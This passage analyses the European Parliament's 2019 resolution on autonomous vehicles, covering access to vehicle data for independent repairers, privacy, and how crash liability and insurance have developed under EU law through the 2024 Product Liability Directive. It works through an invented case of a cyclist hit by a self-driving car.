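The other committees favoured different approaches in the opinions attached to the European Parliament's report. The internal market committee asked for a legislative proposal by the end of 2018, less than three months after its vote, and for "direct, real-time" access for repair and maintenance firms. The industry committee also recalled Parliament's earlier request for a law, but it wanted a common security policy "based on backend server systems", which suits the carmakers' model. The resolution calls for "technology-neutral" access, which avoids choosing between the two.

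The carmakers' association ACEA welcomed the Commission's strategy in May 2018 because it gave priority to "safe and secure" access, according to Autovista24's *ACEA welcomes European efforts on vehicle data security*. The word "secure" in paragraph 8 fits that position well. Carmakers later warned against blanket obligations and the loss of trade secrets, Reuters reported. These concerns are reasonable because detailed readings from a battery or braking system could help a rival copy it, but they are weaker grounds for withholding data that would show a garage that a brake pad is worn.

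Although suppliers sell parts to the carmakers, they also compete with them for spare parts and repairs, and they sided with the independents. Just Auto reported that they wanted manufacturers to disclose all technically available data during vehicle approval and to allow "independent and unmonitored access". Without unmonitored access, a manufacturer that runs the server could see which customers its competitors are serving.

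Repairers, insurers and consumer groups also campaigned for a law. FIA Region I cites a study that found that, without one, the independent aftermarket could lose EUR 26 billion a year by 2030 and EUR 95 billion by 2050. Dealers would gain part of what independent garages lost, so these figures overstate the harm if read as a cost to society. Drivers would be worse off mainly to the extent that weaker competition raised prices or lowered quality.

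Two speakers addressed data access in the plenary debate. Mark Demesmaeker, a Belgian Conservative, asked for "partial" real-time access for third parties, close to what paragraph 8 says. Van de Camp asked the Commission to find a complete balance between personal data, manufacturers' data and aftermarket data, but didn't say what that balance should be.

### A deadline, privacy and free choice

Members were firmer in paragraph 15, where they told the Commission to remove obstacles to the use of vehicle and route data and to have "a robust regulatory system" in place before 1 January 2020, with the same data quality and availability in every member state. The draft had given the deadline only as "in a timely manner". In amendment 60, available on Parltrack, Graswander-Hainz had wanted the Commission to propose the rules by the end of 2018 and to open "the vehicle and its data and resources"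 directly to independent firms.

The deadline was unrealistic. Members voted in January 2019, with European elections due in May, and EU laws commonly take well over a year to negotiate. The deadline is also hard to reconcile with paragraphs 7 and 8, because the Commission could hardly write a strategy, explore whether to legislate and have the finished rules working within twelve months.

In paragraph 16, members asked the Commission to specify which data should be open to everyone in real time and which should stay confidential. The amendment behind this request had also criticised the Commission for neglecting independent service providers and called for "a precise legal framework", but members dropped both parts. Sorting is hard because the same kind of data can belong in both groups. A car's position could be used to warn everyone behind it when it skids on ice, but at three in the morning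 it probably reveals where the owner lives.

Paragraph 16 also called for legal certainty about the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and its rules on electronic communications. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, clarified some of these rules in guidelines finalised in 2021. It considers most data from a connected car to be personal, even technical readings such as the wear on a part, if somebody can link them to a driver or owner. It also advises manufacturers to process data inside the car where possible.

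In paragraph 17, members wanted users to have "control over and access to" their personal data and the data from their vehicles. One amendment had gone further and declared the data the property of drivers and users. Control is more practical than ownership because, if a couple lend their shared car to their daughter, it is unclear which of the three would own the record of her trip.

The draft had also promoted the use of "non-personal, anonymised data" only. Paragraph 18 of the resolution encourages the use of vehicle data "in particular" when they are non-personal and anonymised, which leaves room for personal data. It also makes privacy "an absolute priority". The legal affairs committee had suggested letting drivers use their data to defend themselves after a crash, but the transport committee left this out.

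Paragraphs 64 to 68, on competition, were more favourable to the independent firms. Members asked for vehicle systems that let owners and users choose freely between service providers (65) and for fair market access for independent repairers (66). They noted that "direct and timely access to data and functions" would decide whether competition was fair (67), which is close to what the repairers had argued, but they did not ask anyone to act on it. In paragraph 64, members likewise mentioned the "enabling role" of fair access in keeping vehicles safe, whereas Graswander-Hainz had called equal access "an essential condition".

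In paragraph 68 of the resolution, Parliament wanted the servicing of autonomous vehicles to fall under Regulation 461/2010, which sets competition rules for agreements on repairs and spare parts. In 2023, the Commission extended that regulation until May 2028 and stated in new guidance that data from a vehicle's sensors may be essential for repairs.

### What drivers and garages have now

In paragraph 7, members looked forward to a Commission recommendation that seems never to have appeared. The Commission had promised it for 2018 and planned a "data governance framework" that would enable data sharing. It did consult the public, as a response from the American privacy group EPIC shows.

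Garages already had a stronger right to repair information. Regulation 2018/858, the vehicle approval law that Parliament had passed in 2018, gives independent operators "unrestricted" access to diagnostic information, a word that members kept out of paragraph 8. In October 2023 the EU's Court of Justice enforced the regulation against the carmaker FCA Italy, which had made independent firms register, log in through its server and pay for a subscription before they could use the diagnostic port fully. The court held that manufacturers may not add conditions that the regulation doesn't contain.

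Manufacturers then faced a conflict, because EU law also requires them to protect cars from cyberattacks. The European Commission responded with Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699, which lets manufacturers apply proportionate security measures as long as independent operators keep effective access. In its explanation of the changes, the Commission also expected them to make electric vehicles cheaper to repair. But when new rules on repair information took effect in September 2026, a regional trade body warned in Autohaus' *Freie Werkstätten im Nachteil* that legal rights still had to be put into practice in workshops.

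The broader change came from the Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, which has applied since 12 September 2025. It covers connected products from tractors to washing machines. Anyone who owns, rents or leases a car can ask the manufacturer for any data generated by its use that the manufacturer can readily obtain. The manufacturer must provide the data free of charge, at the same quality as its own, and in real time where relevant and technically feasible. The user can also tell the manufacturer to send the data to another company. That company may have to pay reasonable compensation, though a small firm pays no more than the cost of supplying the data. The very large platforms that the EU classes as "gatekeepers" can't receive data through such requests, and nobody may use the data to develop a competing product.

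The Commission published guidance on vehicle data on the day the Data Act began to apply. Under this non-binding guidance, the right of access covers raw and lightly processed data, such as a sensor reading, but not new information that a manufacturer's software infers from that data. Manufacturers may choose to give access through a server or on board the vehicle, provided the quality is the same.

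The Data Act helps with the worn brake, but only to a limited extent. The driver can now have the wear readings sent to the independent garage, but probably not the manufacturer's estimate of how many kilometres the pad has left. Somebody has to set this up beforehand, whereas the dealer's offer appears automatically. The Act also doesn't give other companies access to the dashboard, so the garage still has to call or message the driver.

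That gap is the main reason independent firms want a separate law for vehicles. In FIA Region I's *Creating a level playing field for vehicle data access* (2021), a coalition of repairers, dealers, mobility services and consumers asked for a proposal by early 2022. The Commission repeatedly postponed the proposal. In CLEPA's *Mobility service providers' group calls for urgent adoption*, the suppliers' association and nine others, including insurers' and consumers' groups, expressed their "dismay" to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

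In March 2025, a draft of the Commission's action plan for the car industry promised "a legislative proposal on access to vehicle data" that year, according to Reuters. Later that month, *Car sector should see EU law for in-vehicle data access* (Newman and Pandiello, 2025) reported that centre-right MEPs also wanted such a proposal. In 2018 the EPP, the main centre-right group, had preferred a strategy instead.

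In early December 2026 the EU still has no such law, and the Commission does not appear to have proposed one. Lawmakers are instead considering changes to the Data Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify EU digital rules and give manufacturers another ground for withholding trade secrets. In October 2026 FIGIEFA, which represents parts distributors, held an event called *One year of the Data Act*. Its agenda covered the remaining barriers to vehicle data and a study of how more than 25 manufacturers are applying the Act.

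## Liability and insurance after a crash

A vehicle's data can help settle who pays after a crash. Van de Camp's July draft called for rules on the responsibilities of drivers and operators, but it had no paragraph on who should pay for damage. The final text has five (paragraphs 20, 21 and 41 to 43), all from the opinion that Emil Radev, a Bulgarian Christian Democrat, drafted for the legal affairs committee. According to the European Parliament's record of the plenary debate, Van de Camp credited the committee with valuable work on liability.

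The transport committee left out the legal affairs committee's argument that a common EU approach would encourage cross-border development and protect consumers. It also left out the internal market committee's warning that injured people might bear risks that nobody yet knew about.

### Who paid in 2018

In paragraph 20, members wrote that the EU's laws on product liability and motor insurance "were not developed to deal with the challenges" of autonomous vehicles. They mentioned "growing evidence" that the rules would be inadequate, but cited none. The Commission had been less worried in its 2018 strategy, where it expected motor insurers to pay victims quickly and then recover the money from the manufacturer if the driving system was defective.

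An invented case shows how far each of them was right. A car drives itself through a town while its owner sits in the front seat without touching the controls. The software fails to recognise a cyclist towing a trailer, and the car hits her. She breaks a hip, which costs her EUR 80,000 in lost earnings and care, and the crash destroys her EUR 400 bicycle. The manufacturer had introduced the error in a software update six months after selling the car.

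National law determines whether those responsible for the car must compensate the victim. In Germany the keeper, usually the owner, is liable for injuries the car causes even if nobody was careless, and can avoid liability only by proving force majeure. In France injured cyclists and pedestrians are entitled to compensation unless their own inexcusable fault was the only cause of the accident. In Ireland an injured cyclist would generally have to prove negligence, and an owner who used the driving system as the manual instructed may not have been negligent.

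The Motor Insurance Directive of 2009 requires insurance for every vehicle and lets victims claim directly from the insurer. However, that insurance only covers liability that exists under national law. A German insurer would therefore pay the cyclist EUR 80,400, while an Irish one could refuse to pay anything because the owner was not at fault.

The cyclist could also claim against the manufacturer. The Product Liability Directive (Council of the European Communities, *Council Directive 85/374/EEC*, 1985) introduced strict liability for defective products, so a manufacturer has to pay whether or not it was careless. According to the European Commission's summary, the victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

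Proving the defect would be the hard part. The manufacturer holds the software and most of the driving logs, and the directive gives the cyclist no right to see them. Her lawyer would need an expert, who would be expensive and might not find the error.

Even if she proved the defect, the manufacturer could still defend itself. It could argue that the defect did not exist when it put the car on the market, which is true of an error introduced by a later update. It could also use the development risk defence, which requires showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A manufacturer also escapes liability if mandatory rules caused the defect, but type-approval alone would not prove that, because the rules seldom dictate how to write the software.

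She would get nothing from the manufacturer for the bicycle in any case. The directive covers damage to private property only above EUR 500, according to an evaluation on EU Monitor.

Paragraph 20's criticism was therefore fair for the product liability rules but less fair for motor insurance. Motor insurance would work much as before in countries like Germany, where the victim's claim never depended on a driver's mistake.

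### What members wanted examined

Paragraph 21 is long and hard to follow because the legal affairs committee assembled it from several people's wording. The amendments on Parltrack show where the pieces came from:

| Request in paragraph 21 | Origin |
|---|---|
| Clarify who bears the damage when a fully autonomous vehicle causes an accident | Radev's draft opinion |
| If a car can drive itself or have a driver, settle who is responsible in each scenario | Amendment 10 |
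| Examine whether liability should shift to the manufacturer, and whether duties on owners and drivers could compensate | Amendment 9 |
| Carry out a thorough assessment | Amendment 13 |
| Consider further EU instruments as artificial intelligence develops | Amendment 11 |

Parltrack's *4 Amendments of Tiemo WÖLKEN related to 2018/2089(INI)* shows that the passage on manufacturers came from Wölken, a German Social Democrat. Agence Europe was wrong, or at least premature, when it reported shortly before the plenary vote that the text favoured manufacturer's liability. Members saw a need "to examine whether" a shift would be justified and asked the Commission to introduce new rules only "if necessary".

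Their reasoning is also odd. They wanted the Commission to consider whether a shift could be justified by the view that technical faults had so far caused very few accidents. That share is low because people have done the driving, so it is weak evidence about cars without drivers, whether it is taken to mean that manufacturers would have little to pay or that they have little to answer for. Wölken's other point is stronger. A company that puts an autonomous vehicle on the market creates a risk, and the law could make it pay for that risk even if it was never careless.

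No law can fully meet the request to identify the responsible party "beyond a shadow of a doubt". For example, an owner might grab the wheel one second before the car hits a cyclist. A law could make the manufacturer responsible for, say, the first ten seconds after a handover, but someone would still have to establish when the owner took the wheel. An event data recorder helps only if it logs who was in control.

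Members also hoped that the mixed-traffic tests in paragraph 41 would provide data for adapting the liability rules. This was sensible, though tests with trained safety drivers show little about how ordinary owners behave.

### Making the manufacturer pay

If the manufacturer were liable for every injury its car caused while driving itself, the cyclist would only need to show that the car hit her while in self-driving mode. She would not have to find the software error or prove that the owner was careless. The manufacturer would pay the EUR 80,400 regardless of the date of the update.

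The best argument for holding the manufacturer liable is that it can prevent the next accident. It writes the software, sees the data from its whole fleet and can correct every car at once, whereas the owner can do little more than switch the system off. The American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin have proposed making manufacturers pay for all injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles once such vehicles are common. They doubt that courts could keep deciding case by case whether complex driving software was defective.

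The cost of manufacturer liability need not make automated cars unaffordable. Suppose 100,000 ordinary cars cause EUR 40 million of damage a year, or EUR 400 per car, and the same number of automated cars cause EUR 10 million. The manufacturer would have to recover EUR 100 per car each year through its prices, but owners would no longer pay EUR 400 in premiums for the same risk. If the automated cars were no safer than ordinary ones, the manufacturer would have to recover the full EUR 400, so it would have a good reason to make them safer.

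Manufacturers would object that they don't control how owners use and maintain their cars. An owner might drive on bald tyres, ignore a warning about a dirty camera or postpone an important update for months. This is why members also wanted the Commission to examine "specific road safety obligations" for owners and "instruction obligations" for drivers. If the accident happened because the owner had ignored the camera warning, the manufacturer could compensate the cyclist and then recover some of the money from the owner.

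Legal scholars have also questioned whether the manufacturer is the right party to hold liable. An expert group that advised the Commission in 2019 wanted strict liability to fall on the operator, meaning whoever controls the risk of using the technology and benefits from it. The operator of a private car might be its owner or a company that supplies the driving software and supports it remotely. German insurers have defended keeper liability because a victim can trace the keeper's insurer through the number plate and doesn't have to argue with a carmaker about software.

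Some members of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, asked in a motion whether liability should be strict or depend on which vehicle was "at fault" under ordinary traffic rules. Applying traffic rules is easier than inspecting the car's software. If a cyclist had the right of way, the car was at fault, whatever went wrong inside it. But under this test, the cyclist would get no compensation if the car had obeyed every rule and still hit her.

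### Insurance without blame

In paragraph 42, members called a no-fault insurance framework "a possible solution" to the gaps in the law. Under such a framework, an injured cyclist would send her medical bills and proof of lost earnings to the car's insurer, which would pay regardless of who was at fault. She could be paid even if she had ridden through a red light, depending on the exceptions in the law.

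Sweden has had something similar since the 1970s. Its compulsory traffic insurance compensates people injured in road accidents, including the driver, regardless of fault. Britain, then still an EU member, chose a narrower arrangement in its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of July 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. British insurers supported this because it spares victims a product liability case.

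The main advantages are speed and certainty. A cyclist with a broken hip needs the money this year, not after a long dispute between engineers. The main risk is that the wrong people bear the cost. If insurers could not recover from manufacturers, car owners would pay for software errors through their premiums, and a careless manufacturer would lose little. If insurers could recover, the software dispute would still happen, but the cyclist would not have to wait for it to end.

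A special system for autonomous vehicles would also treat similar victims differently. Two Irish cyclists could suffer the same injury on the same street, one hit by a driverless car and the other by a distracted driver. The first would get automatic compensation, while the second would have to prove negligence. Covering both would be fairer, but it would mean replacing much of the accident law in some countries, and few governments would do that for a small number of robotaxis.

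Paragraph 42 is a single sentence that does not specify who would pay the premiums, whether victims could still sue or whether insurers could recover their money. Members did not discuss these questions.

### No cap and no legal personality

In paragraph 43, members opposed any limit on "the nature and extent of the damage" that victims could recover. They relied on Parliament's 2017 resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, but went further. That resolution made an exception for property damage and objected only to limits set solely because a machine had caused the harm. Wölken's amendment 16 dropped both qualifications, and the transport committee copied the broader version.

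The law already allowed caps on liability. The 1985 directive let governments cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect at EUR 70 million or more, and Germany set its cap at EUR 85 million. Germany also caps a keeper's strict liability for injuries caused by an automated system at EUR 10 million per accident. Neither cap would reduce the compensation for one cyclist with a broken hip. But a faulty update could cause hundreds of crashes on the same morning, whereas a human error usually causes one, and a cap on total liability might leave each victim with only part of their compensation.

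Insurers have a reasonable argument for liability caps, because they can calculate premiums more easily when they know the largest possible loss. Parliament adopted this view in October 2020, but its proposal to cap the strict liability of operators of high-risk AI systems at EUR 2 million for death or injury is hard to reconcile with paragraph 43 of the 2019 resolution.

The 2017 resolution had also asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that could be liable for the harm they cause. In amendment 21, a member of the legal affairs committee proposed dropping the idea for autonomous vehicles. The committee did not include this in its opinion, and the resolution does not mention the idea. Legal personality would not have helped the cyclist much. She could have sued the car, but it could have paid her only if the owner or manufacturer had set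 money aside for it, and insurance already provides money for such claims. The 2019 expert group also considered legal personality unnecessary.

### What the EU changed

The EU revised the Motor Insurance Directive in 2021. During the negotiations, the legal affairs committee's rapporteur wanted the "use of a vehicle" defined as broadly as possible to protect victims, according to an opinion published by the European Parliament (2018). The revised directive covers any use consistent with a vehicle's function as a means of transport, whether moving or stationary. It also raised the minimum cover for injuries to EUR 1.3 million per victim or EUR 6.45 million per accident. It did not introduce no-fault insurance. The Commission must report by the end of 2030 on how well the directive works for autonomous vehicles.

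In September 2022 the Commission proposed two further laws, a new Product Liability Directive and an AI Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people who had to prove fault by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. An Irish cyclist, for example, might have used it against a robotaxi operator that had ignored safety warnings.

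The Commission withdrew the AI liability proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament was still arguing about the decision in October 2026. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Greens also wanted a new liability law. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. However, the AI Act does not give an injured person a claim for damages.

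The new Product Liability Directive did become law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) keeps strict liability for manufacturers, but removes most of the obstacles the cyclist would have met under the old rules:

| The cyclist's problem | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is in software | Covered as part of the car, but disputed for software supplied separately | Software is a product, including AI systems |
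| The manufacturer holds the evidence | No right to see it | A court can order disclosure |
| A later update caused the error | The manufacturer can argue that the defect arose after the sale | No defence if the manufacturer controlled the update |
| The bicycle is worth EUR 400 | Below the threshold | Covered |
| Many people suffer from the same defect | Governments may cap total liability | No cap |

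She still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but a court can presume some of these. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that a product is presumed defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. Mondaq's *Defective by design* adds a third case, when the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption, and the court can protect the manufacturer's trade secrets.

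A court might well regard a car that hits a visible cyclist in daylight as an obvious malfunction. If it did not, she could rely on a rule for technically complex products, which requires her to show only that a defect was likely when proof would be excessively difficult. The manufacturer would then probably have to pay her the full EUR 80,400.

In Germany or France she would still do better to claim from the motor insurer because that is quicker. The directive mainly helps the insurer there recover its money from the manufacturer afterwards. It makes the biggest difference in a country like Ireland, where the manufacturer may be the only party she can hold liable.

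### When the new rules start

The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Cars already on the road by then stay under the old rules, unless a later update changes one so substantially that it legally counts as a new product. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the original text gave the wrong day and was later corrected.

Each country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December, and many have been slow. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps but published no draft. The firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany seems to have finished since, because Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, told German readers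 on 1 December that the new law would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

A directive binds governments, and a private person generally can't enforce it against a company until it is part of national law. If Ireland misses the deadline for putting the new directive into national law, the cyclist may have to rely on the old Irish rules, although judges should interpret them in line with the directive as far as they can.

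### What remains national

National law still decides whether a keeper, driver or fleet operator is liable, and whether the victim has to prove fault. Parliament wanted clear answers to these questions in every scenario, but EU law provides them only for the manufacturer. The answer can therefore change when a car crosses a border. If a German family takes its self-driving car to Ireland and the car injures a cyclist there, Irish law will normally decide whether the family is liable.

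Countries also decide how to calculate compensation and how much to award for pain and suffering. They have some choice over whether to allow the development risk defence, which could let a manufacturer escape liability for an undiscoverable software error. Reed Smith reports that Germany keeps this defence, while Finland will continue to exclude it.
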